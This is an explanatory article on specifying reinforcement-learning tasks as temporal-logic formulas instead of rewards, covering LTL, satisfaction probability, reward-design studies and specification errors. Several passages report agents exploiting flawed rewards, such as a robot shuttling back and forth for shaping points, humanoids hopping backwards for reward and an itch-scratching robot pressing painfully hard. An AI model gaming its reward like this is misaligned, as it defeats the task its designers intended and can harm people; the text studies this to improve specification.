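# Maximising the probability of satisfying temporal-logic goals instead of expected reward

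## Returns, temporal-logic formulas and satisfaction probability

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and observing the results. Usually, a designer assigns a numerical reward to each step, and the agent learns to maximise the expected total reward. But the designer usually wants a task done, such as getting a robot to its dock or keeping a pole upright. In a smaller body of research, the designer therefore writes the task as a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how events unfold over time, and the agent learns to maximise the probability of satisfying that formula.

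### States, policies and returns

Both approaches model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) defines an MDP as a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, an initial state, and a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. A reinforcement-learning agent does not know $P$ and has to learn from the transitions it observes.

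A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. A Markovian policy depends only on the current state, while a non-Markovian policy can use the whole history of states and actions. The current state is enough for maximising expected discounted reward, but often not for maximising the probability of satisfying a temporal-logic formula, as a later example shows.

Running a policy in an MDP produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$. The theory treats trajectories as infinite. A task that ends fits this convention if its last state loops back to itself forever.

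Write $r_i$ for the reward on step $i$. The return of a trajectory is the accumulated reward, usually with later rewards scaled down:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i r_i$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps late counts for 0.81. Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite if the rewards are bounded, and it also favours early reward over late reward, whether or not the designer wants this.

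Since the environment is random, one policy can produce many different returns. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ from state $s$ onwards. A return splits into its first reward plus $\gamma$ times the return of everything afterwards, and taking expectations on both sides gives the Bellman equation, here for a Markovian policy that picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$:

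$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\bigr]$$

Here $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for that transition. The equation relates the value of each state to the values of the states one step away, so an algorithm can improve its estimates one transition at a time, without needing a whole trajectory. For the best policy, the equation has the same form, with a maximum over actions instead of an average. Most standard reinforcement learning algorithms rely on some version of this recursion, which holds because the return is a sum.

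### Formulas over trajectories

A temporal-logic formula is built from propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a state, such as "the robot is at the dock". The labelling function specifies which propositions hold in each state. Applying it to each state of a trajectory in order gives a sequence of labels, and the formula is true or false of that sequence.

The language in most of this work is linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists first used to specify how software and other systems should behave, following work by Amir Pnueli in 1977. LTL has the ordinary connectives "and", "or" and "not", plus four temporal operators:

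- X φ ("next") holds if φ is true one step from now.
- F φ ("eventually") holds if φ is true now or at some later step.
- G φ ("always") holds if φ is true now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if there is a step at which ψ is true, and φ is true at every step before it.

The operator U ("until") is stricter than the English word. Someone can obey "wait here until the bus comes" even if no bus ever comes, but φ U ψ is false if ψ never becomes true. U is also looser in one respect, since φ can be true or false from the moment ψ becomes true. Two of the four operators are shorthand. F φ stands for "true U φ", and G φ stands for "not F not φ", which means that φ is never false.

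In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) reviewed the standard control problems of reinforcement learning and found LTL a natural way to express them. Three of these problems give a fair idea of the language.

In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole hinged on top of it. The formula is G up. *Cart Pole* in Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, ends an episode when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from vertical, so "up" can mean a lean of at most 12 degrees. It also ends the episode when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre of the track. G up omits that condition, so a designer who cares about it has to add a proposition for it. The standard reward is +1 for every step.

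In Mountain-Car, a car in a valley has too weak an engine to drive straight up the hill, so it must rock back and forth to gather speed. The formula is F goal, and in Gymnasium's *Mountain Car* the goal is any position of 0.5 or more. Its standard reward is −1 per step, because the aim is to reach the flag as quickly as possible. F goal does not depend on arrival time, so a car that arrives after ten thousand steps satisfies it as fully as one that arrives after a hundred.

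The third problem is to swing a pendulum up and hold it there. Its formula is F G up, which means that at some point the pendulum is up and stays up from then on. The reverse order, G F up, means that at every moment the pendulum is up or will be up later. A pendulum that keeps spinning through the top forever therefore satisfies G F up but violates F G up.

Temporal operators can be nested to describe longer tasks. Littman and colleagues write the taxi problem, in which a driver must collect a passenger and then deliver them, as F (collected and F delivered). A standing requirement such as "whenever the battery is low, eventually recharge" is written as G (low implies F charged).

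### Satisfaction probability

A trajectory either satisfies a formula or violates it. Because the policy and the environment are both random, it makes sense to judge a policy by its satisfaction probability, which is the probability that a trajectory it produces satisfies the formula.

The change from rewards is smaller than it may sound. Yang and colleagues put both objectives in one frame: an objective is a function $\kappa$ that assigns a number to each trajectory $w$, and the worth of a policy is the expectation of that number over the trajectories the policy produces. For rewards the number is the return. For a formula φ it is an indicator, equal to 1 if the trajectory satisfies φ and 0 if it does not:

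$$\kappa_{\text{reward}}(w) = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i r_i \qquad\qquad \kappa_{\varphi}(w) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w \text{ satisfies } \varphi \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The expectation of a 0-or-1 quantity is the probability that it equals 1, so $\mathbb{E}[\kappa_\varphi(w)]$ is the satisfaction probability. Maximising it therefore means maximising an expectation, and the two objectives differ only in the quantity they average.

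That difference can reverse the ranking of two policies. In an example with invented numbers, one Cart-Pole policy always drops the pole at step 450, while another drops it at step 10 in a fifth of its runs and otherwise keeps it up for the full 500 steps, where the Gymnasium episode stops. With +1 per step and no discounting, the first policy has an expected return of 450 and the second has 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 500 = 402. But the first policy satisfies the formula "up at each of the 500 steps", which can be written in LTL as a long chain of X operators, with probability 0, and the second satisfies it with probability 0.8. The first policy is better if each second of balance is worth something in itself, but if the pole stands in for a rocket on its way to orbit, the second is better because 450 good steps followed by a fall are worth nothing.

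The example used 500 steps because a finite run is enough to determine whether that formula holds. The original formula, G up, is violated as soon as the pole falls, but no finite run can show that it is satisfied, since the pole could always fall on the next step. With F goal, an observer can see the formula succeed when the run reaches the goal, but can never be sure from the trajectory alone that it has failed. Satisfaction probabilities for such formulas are well defined, but estimating them from finite experience is a serious problem.

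An indicator also treats all failures alike, from near misses to disasters. A robustness score is a finer measure that assigns each trajectory a real number. The score is at least 0 exactly when the trajectory satisfies the formula, and its magnitude is the margin of success or failure. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (So, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition in which each proposition has a numerical margin at each step, F takes the largest margin over time, G takes the smallest, and U combines the two.

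### A robot, a dock and a pit

We can compare the objectives using a small example in which a robot has to reach its charging dock without falling into a pit. It can take one of two routes from the start. The short route is a single move past the edge of the pit, which ends at the dock with probability 0.9 and in the pit with probability 0.1. The long route takes 20 moves along a safe corridor and always ends at the dock. As an MDP, this has 22 states (the start, 19 corridor cells, the dock and the pit), and the robot has a choice only at the start. The dock and the pit each loop to themselves, so the robot never leaves either one.

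The propositions are "dock" and "pit", each true in exactly one state, and the formula is

(not pit) U dock.

Tasks of this form, where the agent must reach a target and avoid forbidden states until it does, are called reach-avoid tasks. Neither requirement can be dropped in general. If the robot could also wait at the start forever, waiting would satisfy G (not pit), which requires only safety, but violate the until formula, because the robot would never dock. F dock, which requires only arrival, gives the same probabilities as the until formula here only because the robot cannot leave the pit. If there were a ramp, a robot that fell in, climbed out and then docked would satisfy F dock but violate (not pit) U dock.

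The satisfaction probability is 0.9 on the short route and 1 on the long route. A policy that takes the short route with probability $q$ and the long route otherwise scores $0.9q + (1 - q) = 1 - 0.1q$. This is largest at $q = 0$, so the best policy under this objective always takes the long route. Docking counts as 1 however many moves it takes, so the 19 extra moves on the long route do not lower its score. A discounted return does penalise those moves, and which route it favours depends on the discount factor.

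This example also has a recursion much like Bellman's. The formula φ U ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ U ψ is true from the next step. So let $V(s)$ be the highest satisfaction probability achievable from state $s$. At the dock it is 1, in the pit it is 0, and everywhere else

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s')$$

with no rewards and no discount factor. Every corridor cell leads surely to the dock, so each has value 1. At the start the short route gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, the long route gives 1, and the maximum is 1. The calculation needs only the robot's current position because, in every state where the outcome is still open, what remains to be done is the same formula as at the beginning.

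Some formulas require the agent to have a memory of its progress. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once, written (not petrol) U (petrol and X G (not petrol)). At home the car can either stay put or drive to the station, from which it always returns home. A policy that depends only on the current state satisfies the formula with probability 0. If it never chooses to drive, the car never visits the station, and if it drives with any positive probability, the car almost surely visits the station infinitely often over an infinite run. A policy that also keeps track of whether the car has been to the station satisfies the formula with probability 1. An automaton, a small machine that reads the labels as they arrive, can supply this memory.

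The designer of the docking robot first asks whether a reward would do the job, and what behaviour it would favour if it did not quite match the task. If a formula looks better, someone has to write it, and someone has to build the labelling function that detects docks and pits from real sensor readings. One training method couples the environment to an automaton and gives the robot a reward derived from it; another learns value functions built on maxima and minima over time. The designer will want to know what a finite amount of experience can guarantee about the resulting policy, and will need some way to get learning started if an untrained robot almost never docks. The formula does not cover energy, delay or half-finished jobs, so the designer must decide how to account for them, and whether a very long detour is acceptable for a slightly higher probability of satisfying the formula.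 Someone then has to check the trained policy, by testing or by proof where possible, and explain its failures to the people who will work alongside the robot.

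## Why a reward stands in for the task

The designer of the docking robot could begin with the simplest reward, which is 1 when the robot docks and 0 on every other step. Researchers call this kind of reward sparse. It measures only the outcome, which follows Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's advice in their standard textbook that a reward should specify what the agent has to achieve, not how.

But designers rarely use sparse rewards. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, explain that current algorithms struggle to learn from such infrequent signals. An untrained robot may wander for thousands of moves without docking, and until it docks it has no evidence that one policy is better than another. The usual remedy is reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards for behaviour that tends to lead to success, such as getting closer to the dock.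 These added rewards are proxies, and an agent can collect them without doing the task. If the robot earns a point for every move towards the dock and loses nothing for moving away, it can earn more by going back and forth than by docking. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policies unchanged, but a designer has to choose them deliberately.

### Trial and error

Most designers find a dense reward by trial and error. They write one, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does, and adjust the numbers until the behaviour looks right. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward this way.

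Booth and colleagues studied what this practice does to rewards in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps, and the true measure of its success is how many of them it spends not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and on each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. A candidate reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

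Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such rewards with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the true measure. Then they changed the discount factor and ranked the rewards again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07 between discounts of 0.99 and 0.8, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the learning rate, which controls how far each new observation shifts the agent's estimates, gave a correlation of 0.11. So a designer who tunes a reward by watching agents is partly tuning it to one algorithm and its settings, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting.

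The ranking used scores accumulated over all of training, so it reflected both the behaviour a reward favours and how quickly an agent learns from it. Booth and colleagues separated these effects in a study with 30 participants, who ranged from advanced undergraduates to a postdoctoral researcher. Participants had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same grid world. The researchers then computed the best policy for each submitted reward directly, and checked whether it did as well on the true measure as the best policy for that measure. Because this test involves no learning, any failure is due to the reward.

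When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards passed, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. The other 53% did not encode the task, even though the world had only four relevant numbers. Most of these participants had rated each state by how good it seemed and forgotten that an agent adds up the ratings. One participant gave 0.3 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, because quenched thirst seemed good, so the best policy was to stand at the water and drink indefinitely.

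The difference between the layouts supports an older proposal by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (*Inverse Reward Design*, 2017) that an agent should treat its reward as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. They argued that designers write a reward with certain training scenarios in mind. In a new scenario, that reward may favour something the designer never considered.

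### Rewards for driving

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and studied ten of them closely. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the return for a car that stays parked and for one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return.

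They also calculated how much risk each reward would make worthwhile. To see how this works, take an example from Muslimani and colleagues, in which a successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0, and a crash −50. If the car crashes with probability $c$, driving has an expected return of

$$10(1-c) - 50c = 10 - 60c,$$

which is positive whenever $c$ is below 1/6. An agent maximising this return would set out even if it crashed on one trip in seven. When Knox and colleagues did the same for the nine published rewards, none required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even under the most cautious reward, driving would still have been worthwhile for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply, but the others have no such excuse.

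A large crash penalty may teach an unskilled beginner never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty during training and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, rather than keeping it small permanently. They also heard from researchers behind eight publications, all of whom had designed their rewards by trial and error. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the complaint that driving researchers give reward design too little attention.

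A formula would not automatically fix the parked-car problem. Under (not crash) U destination, a parked car and a crashed car both score 0, so a car with a 1% chance of arriving safely scores higher than one that stays parked. A designer who wants the car to refuse dangerous trips still has to specify that.

### Better tools for the same loop

More recently, Muslimani and colleagues proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to make trial and error better informed. It compares a reward with the judgements of a person who picks the better trajectory in each of a set of pairs. If there are no ties, the coefficient is the share of pairs in which the person's choice has the higher return under that reward, minus the share in which it has the lower return. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and a designer can compute it without training an agent.

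Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested the coefficient on 11 practitioners tuning the eight weights of a reward for landing a spacecraft in a simulator. Five of them saw the returns of example trajectories, and the other six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the first group's rewards landed on the pad in 20% of runs, compared with 63% for the second group. With so few participants, the size of the gain is very uncertain (the standard errors are about 20 percentage points). The coefficient also did not save much labour, since participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

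Language models can now run the reward-design loop themselves. A model writes several reward functions as programs, a learning algorithm trains a policy on each, and the model revises the programs based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods of this kind and includes a small human study. On two tasks in which a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reference reward. Two of the paper's authors rated these nine policies and judged them all unnatural. To check whether the learning algorithm was to blame, the researchers wrote simple scripts by hand. These earned comparable reward by hopping backwards or rocking in place, which showed that the fault was in the reference reward. In another task, a robot that scratched a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed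 on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. A faster search for rewards can therefore still produce the wrong behaviour if the score that guides the search is itself a proxy.

The evidence is mixed on whether people should state goals instead of rewards. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) showed non-experts a video of a robot's behaviour and asked them to specify it, once as a goal and once as a table of rewards. To the researchers' surprise, 47% of the reward specifications were correct, compared with only 18% of the goals. The most common mistake in the goals was to list facts that were true only along the way, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later puts down. In a test with just five participants, new versions of the videos highlighted which facts had stopped being true, and 67% of the rewards and 73% of the goals were correct. Participants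 found goals much easier to specify, and in the main study they took almost twice as long to write rewards.

These goals described only the final state. A temporal-logic formula can also include the intermediate steps, as in F (holding and F delivered), so it might suit people who think of a task as a procedure. However, the study did not test formulas, and its tasks were small and had no randomness.

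### One reward in several buildings

Suppose the docking robot gets the sparse reward, 1 on arrival, with a discount factor of 0.99. On the short route it docks on the first move with probability 0.9, so its expected return is 0.9. On the long route it always docks, but the reward arrives 19 steps later and is worth $0.99^{19}$, or about 0.826. A robot that maximises expected return therefore takes the short route and ends up in the pit one time in ten.

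The designer can correct this by discounting less. The long route has the higher return if $\gamma^{19} > 0.9$, which requires a discount factor above about 0.9945. The designer can also keep the discount factor at 0.99 and add a penalty $c$ for falling into the pit. The short route then returns $0.9 - 0.1c$, which is below the long route's 0.826 if $c$ is above about 0.74.

Either correction works in this building. In another building, where the safe corridor takes 200 moves, both thresholds change:

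| Safe route | Its return at discount 0.99 | Discount needed without a penalty | Pit penalty needed at discount 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 moves | 0.826 | above 0.9945 | above 0.74 |
| 200 moves | 0.135 | above 0.9995 | above 7.6 |

Setting one very large penalty does not solve the problem either. Suppose the edge of the pit is less slippery, so that the short route fails only 1% of the time, and the safe corridor takes 200 moves. At a discount of 0.99, the penalty now has to exceed about 85 before the robot takes the corridor. In a second building, the only way to the dock is a short route that fails 10% of the time, and the robot can wait at the start. Any penalty above 9 makes the expected return of trying negative there, so the robot waits forever. No single penalty gives the policy with the highest satisfaction probability in both buildings, whereas the formula (not pit) U dock needs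 no adjustment.

The discount causes the problem here. Without it, the expected return of the sparse reward is the probability of docking, so it ranks the two routes as the formula does. Knox and colleagues regard discounting in tasks that end as an aid to learning, not as part of the task, and Booth and colleagues note that practitioners typically choose the discount factor to make learning workable. But in this example the discount factor also determines whether the robot risks the pit.

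### Counting bad states

Removing the discount does not always make the reward match the task. Suppose a robot should avoid certain bad states, such as flower beds, and receives a penalty of 1 for each step it spends in one. One path crosses exactly one bad state. On another, the robot avoids them all with probability 0.7 but slides through ten with probability 0.3. The expected number of bad visits is 1 on the first path and 0.3 × 10 = 3 on the second, so the first has the higher expected return. But the second is more likely to satisfy the formula G (not bad), which means never entering a bad state, with probability 0.7 compared with 0 for the first.

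A bigger penalty does not change the order, because it multiplies both totals by the same factor. But a change to the environment can reverse the order. If the slide crosses three bad states instead of ten, the expected number of visits falls to 0.9, and the penalty and the formula again give the same ranking.

The first path may be the right choice. If each visit crushes more flowers, three visits are worse than one and the designer should count them. The reward is wrong only if the designer cares whether the robot ever enters a flower bed, not how often. In that case the designer could end the run at the first bad state, so that the expected number of visits equals the probability of any visit. That works in a simulator, but a real robot still has to get home after entering a flower bed.

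Littman and colleagues argue that rewards are an excellent way to control an agent but a poor way to specify behaviour independently of the environment. They therefore propose GLTL, a variant of LTL whose operators can expire at random, as an intermediate language between the designer's intention and the reward. In their approach, the designer writes one formula, and the reward the agent learns from can differ between environments.

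### The reward hypothesis

The rewards in the examples so far fail, but a defender of rewards can reply that the designer should have chosen better ones. Sutton's reward hypothesis is the general version of this reply. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step.

In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver and colleagues made the more ambitious proposal that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and the abilities that go with it. If they are right, a sufficiently good learner might develop perception, planning and language because these help it earn reward. But the designer of the docking robot would still have to work out which reward to write.

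The reward hypothesis itself bears more directly on that choice, and in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) Bowling and colleagues worked out when it is true. They start from a person's preferences over outcomes, including random outcomes, and prove that under four assumptions about what the hypothesis means, a Markov reward can represent those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. A Markov reward is one that depends only on the current transition, not on what happened earlier. Four of the axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

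- Completeness: for any two outcomes, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- Independence: if they prefer A to B, they still do when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

This result strongly favours rewards, because anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms can in principle express them as a reward, and Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that constructs it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that whoever writes down a Markov reward also commits to the axioms, and so rules out goals that cannot be compared or traded off. For example, a designer may think that no number of delivered parcels justifies any increase in the chance of injuring someone. That designer rejects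 continuity, so no finite injury penalty will represent their view exactly.

Satisfaction probability is also an expectation, so anyone who ranks policies by it accepts the same four axioms. The difference between rewards and formulas lies in the fifth axiom, which concerns time.

A Markov reward over the car's positions ranks any two futures the same way after every history, but the task of visiting the petrol station exactly once requires a ranking that depends on the history. When two futures follow the same history, each total return is the reward from that history plus the same discount multiplied by the return of the future, so the future with the higher return always gives the higher total. In the car's case, one future is to stay at home forever, and the other is to visit the station once and then stay at home. Only the second satisfies the formula if the car has never been to the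 station, and only the first does if it has already been there once.

### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Bowling and colleagues describe the preferences for which a reward exists. Abel and colleagues had earlier started from tasks instead, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They considered three ways to define a task, for instance as a set of acceptable policies, and proved that under each definition, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. They also gave efficient algorithms that decide whether a suitable reward exists and construct one if it does.

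A small example shows how such a task can arise. A robot shuttles between two halls along a passage with a left lane and a right lane, and to avoid confusing pedestrians it should always keep to the same side. Either side will do. In LTL, this is

(G not right) or (G not left).

Consider policies that choose one lane for the outward trip and one for the way back. There are four of them, and two are acceptable: left both ways, and right both ways. Let $x_L$ and $x_R$ be the discounted reward that the robot collects on the outward trip in each lane, and let $y_L$ and $y_R$ be the same for the trip back, all measured from the start of a round trip. Suppose that both lanes take the same time. The return of a round trip is then an $x$ plus a $y$, and every later round trip repeats it with the same extra discount. Whatever rewards the designer chooses,

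$$(x_L + y_L) + (x_R + y_R) = (x_L + y_R) + (x_R + y_L).$$

The left side adds up the returns of the two acceptable policies, and the right side adds up those of the two unacceptable ones. The sums are equal, so if both acceptable policies had the highest possible return, both unacceptable ones would have it too, since neither can exceed the maximum. So a Markov reward over these states cannot make exactly the two acceptable policies optimal. Satisfaction probability can, because it is 1 for the acceptable policies and 0 for the others.

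The designer could reward the robot only for keeping left. This gives acceptable behaviour, but it rules out an option the designer was happy to allow, which would matter in a building where the left lane is blocked.

Some tasks that no reward can express give no reason to prefer temporal-logic formulas, because formulas cannot express them either. In one counterexample from Abel and colleagues, two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. Both produce the same trajectories from the start state, so no reward can favour one over the other. A temporal-logic formula cannot do so either, because its truth also depends only on the trajectory.

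In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), Skalse and Abate studied three broader classes of task, namely multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks. With several objectives, a designer might want to improve whichever is doing worst instead of maximising a weighted sum. A risk-sensitive designer might prefer a guaranteed return of 50 to a coin toss between 0 and 100, although the expected returns are equal. Modal tasks concern what could happen, such as "always be able to get back to the start". Standard LTL cannot express that requirement, because an LTL formula is evaluated on a single trajectory, which does not show whether a robot that never returned could have done so.

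A defender of rewards can handle both the petrol station and the two lanes by adding information to the state. If the state records which lane the robot used first, a penalty for using the other lane makes both acceptable policies optimal. A reward machine does this by giving the reward function a finite memory. The designer then has to decide what the memory should record, but in these examples the formula already determines that it should record whether the car has been to the station and which lanes the robot has used.

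## Writing the formula and labelling the states

Suppose a designer wants an office robot to take a parcel from the mailroom to a desk, recharge when its battery is low, and never enter the stairwell. *Toward Assured Autonomy with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, 2024) lists similar instructions among those that LTL can easily specify.

### From a sentence to a formula

The designer first chooses the propositions. Three of them, "mailroom", "desk" and "stairs", are true when the robot is in those places. "Low" is true when the battery is below 20%, and "charging" is true when the robot is on its charger. The designer then writes a clause for each requirement:

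- F mailroom and F desk
- low implies F charging
- G (not stairs)

The draft formula joins the three clauses with "and". It contains two mistakes. A good way to find them is to write down some short trajectories, decide in which ones the robot did its job, and check whether those are exactly the ones that satisfy the formula. Each trajectory in the table is a sequence of labels, the last of which repeats forever.

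| Labels, in order | Should it pass? | Draft | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| mailroom; none; desk; none | yes | passes | passes |
| desk; none; mailroom; none | no | passes | fails |
| mailroom; low; low and desk; low | no | passes | fails |
| mailroom; low; low and charging; desk; none | yes | passes | passes |
| mailroom; stairs; desk; none | no | fails | fails |

The draft accepts the second trajectory because F mailroom and F desk requires both visits but not their order. To require the order, the designer writes F (mailroom and F desk), which has the same form as the taxi formula. The third trajectory passes because the recharge clause has no G, so it applies only to the first step. The battery is not low on that step, and an implication is true whenever its condition is false. The corrected formula is

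F (mailroom and F desk) and G (low implies F charging) and G (not stairs).

The first trajectory still satisfies the recharge clause only because the battery never runs low. It would also satisfy G (low implies F stairs), so it is not evidence that the designer wrote the clause correctly. Every implication needs at least one test in which its condition is true. A badly chosen threshold can cause the same problem. If "low" means below 5% but the robot shuts down at 8%, "low" never becomes true, and a robot that shuts down in a corridor satisfies the clause.

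Writing the formula also raises questions that the original sentence left open. For example, the corrected formula allows a robot with a low battery to deliver the parcel before charging. The designer can forbid this with G (low implies ((not desk) U charging)), but then a robot whose battery becomes low just as it reaches the desk also fails. The operator F has no deadline, so a robot that runs flat still satisfies the recharge clause if a colleague carries it to the charger the next day. If that should count as a failure, the designer can add a proposition "empty" and write G (low implies ((not empty) U charging)).

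A bigger gap is that none of the propositions refers to the parcel, so a robot can satisfy the formula by driving from the mailroom to the desk without it. If a sensor could detect that the parcel is on the desk, the clause F delivered could replace F (mailroom and F desk). The formula would be shorter and closer to what the designer wants, but it would depend on a detector that is harder to build.

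### Finite and infinite trajectories

These formulas apply to infinite trajectories, but many tasks end. A trace is a sequence of labels, and LTL over finite traces (LTLf) applies the same formulas to trajectories that have a last step. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) reports that most work on specifying rewards in logic now uses LTLf.

In LTLf, G φ requires φ to hold through the last step, and F φ requires φ to come true by then. X φ is always false on the last step, because there is no next step. These rules can change a formula's meaning. On infinite trajectories, G (X charging) means that the robot is charging at every step after the first, but no finite trajectory satisfies it. The two pendulum formulas F G up and G F up differ on infinite trajectories but are equivalent on finite ones, where both require only that the pendulum is up at the last step. If the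 parcel robot's trajectory ends with its shift, a battery that becomes low in the final second violates the recharge clause, because the robot has no time left to charge.

LTLf is often more concise when the end of the task has a meaning of its own. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues give the example of a busy philosopher who, if she wants to eat her ice cream, has to do so before it melts. If the trajectory ends when the ice cream melts, G (wants implies F eats) is enough. On infinite trajectories, the writer needs another proposition, "melted", and has to state that the ice cream eventually melts and stays melted, and that she eats it before then. LTLf is therefore usually the better choice for a delivery with a natural end, while a patrol that should continue indefinitely needs infinite trajectories.

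Formulas on infinite trajectories also differ in whether a finite part of a trajectory can settle them. Yang and colleagues use a classification by Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli, and three of its classes matter most here:

- **Finitary:** a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether the formula is true or false. An example is (not stairs) and X (not stairs), which covers only the first two steps.
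- **Guarantee:** if the formula is true, some finite beginning of the trajectory proves it. An example is F (mailroom and F desk).
- **Safety:** if the formula is false, some finite beginning proves it. An example is G (not stairs).

The finitary formulas are exactly those that are both guarantee and safety formulas. The recharge clause, G (low implies F charging), belongs to none of these classes. After any finite beginning, the robot might still charge whenever its battery runs low, or the battery might run low and never be charged again. Adding a deadline makes the clause a safety formula. For example, G (low implies (charging or X charging or X X charging)) gives the robot two steps to start charging, and a finite trajectory can show that it missed the deadline. A formula's class also determines whether a finite amount of experience can guarantee a nearly optimal policy in an unknown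 environment.

### How people get LTL wrong

LTL can express the parcel task, but people often write the wrong formula. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the study in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after two of them attended a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They ran four rounds of surveys over two years with students from an applied logic course and researchers who had already encountered LTL.

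Writing formulas was much harder than reading them. When translating formulas into English, a class of 57 students got 23% wrong and 29 researchers got 15% wrong. When translating English into formulas, they got 47% and 28% wrong. In a final round, 11 students explained their reasoning aloud, and 47% of the formulas they wrote were also wrong. The students could check a formula's syntax but were asked not to check its meaning with software, so writers with better tools might make fewer mistakes.

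The most common error was to leave out a G, as in the draft's recharge clause. Some respondents also lost the order of events by writing (x U y) and F z instead of x U (y and F z), which requires z to happen at or after the moment y ends the wait. Others wrote F (x and X G (not x)) for "x happens exactly once". That formula only requires x to have a last occurrence, so the car from the petrol-station example could visit ten times and still satisfy it.

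Many respondents also misunderstood U. About half of the 57 students, and nine of the 11 in the final round, gave at least one translation in which the second part of an until formula never had to come true. Others assumed that the first part had to become false as soon as the second became true. Some mistakes came from ambiguous English. "Blue will turn on" could mean that the blue light is on now or later, or that it is off now and comes on later. Greenman and colleagues counted the second reading as reasonable even though they had intended the first.

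In the later study of finite traces, Greenman and colleagues surveyed three groups who already knew LTL and found that 21%, 25% and 34% of the formulas they wrote were wrong. The highest rate came from a group of mainly attendees at a research symposium on finite-trace logic, who received no introduction to its rules. Students new to temporal logic got 66% wrong before a lecture on LTL and 63% wrong after it, although the second survey was harder. When the three experienced groups judged whether a given trajectory satisfied a given formula, their error rates were only 2% to 8%. The writing and judging questions were not matched for difficulty, but the gap supports testing a formula on example trajectories.

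### Translation by language models

A language model can also translate an ordinary sentence into a formula. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) divides this job into three steps. The system first finds the phrases that stand for propositions and replaces them with placeholders. It then writes a formula over the placeholders, and finally matches each phrase to a condition in the robot's world. In one warehouse task, for instance, it has to recognise that "long chair" refers to the object named "bench" in the warehouse.

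For the second step, a small model trained for this purpose wrote the right formula every time on all three new datasets when given sentences with the correct placeholders. But when English and colleagues combined the best components for all three steps, only 46% to 60% of the final formulas were correct, mainly because the systems matched phrases to the wrong conditions. The most recent language model they tested was GPT-4.1-mini, so current models may do considerably better. The dataset has only 43 underlying sentence patterns, which makes the success on the second step less impressive.

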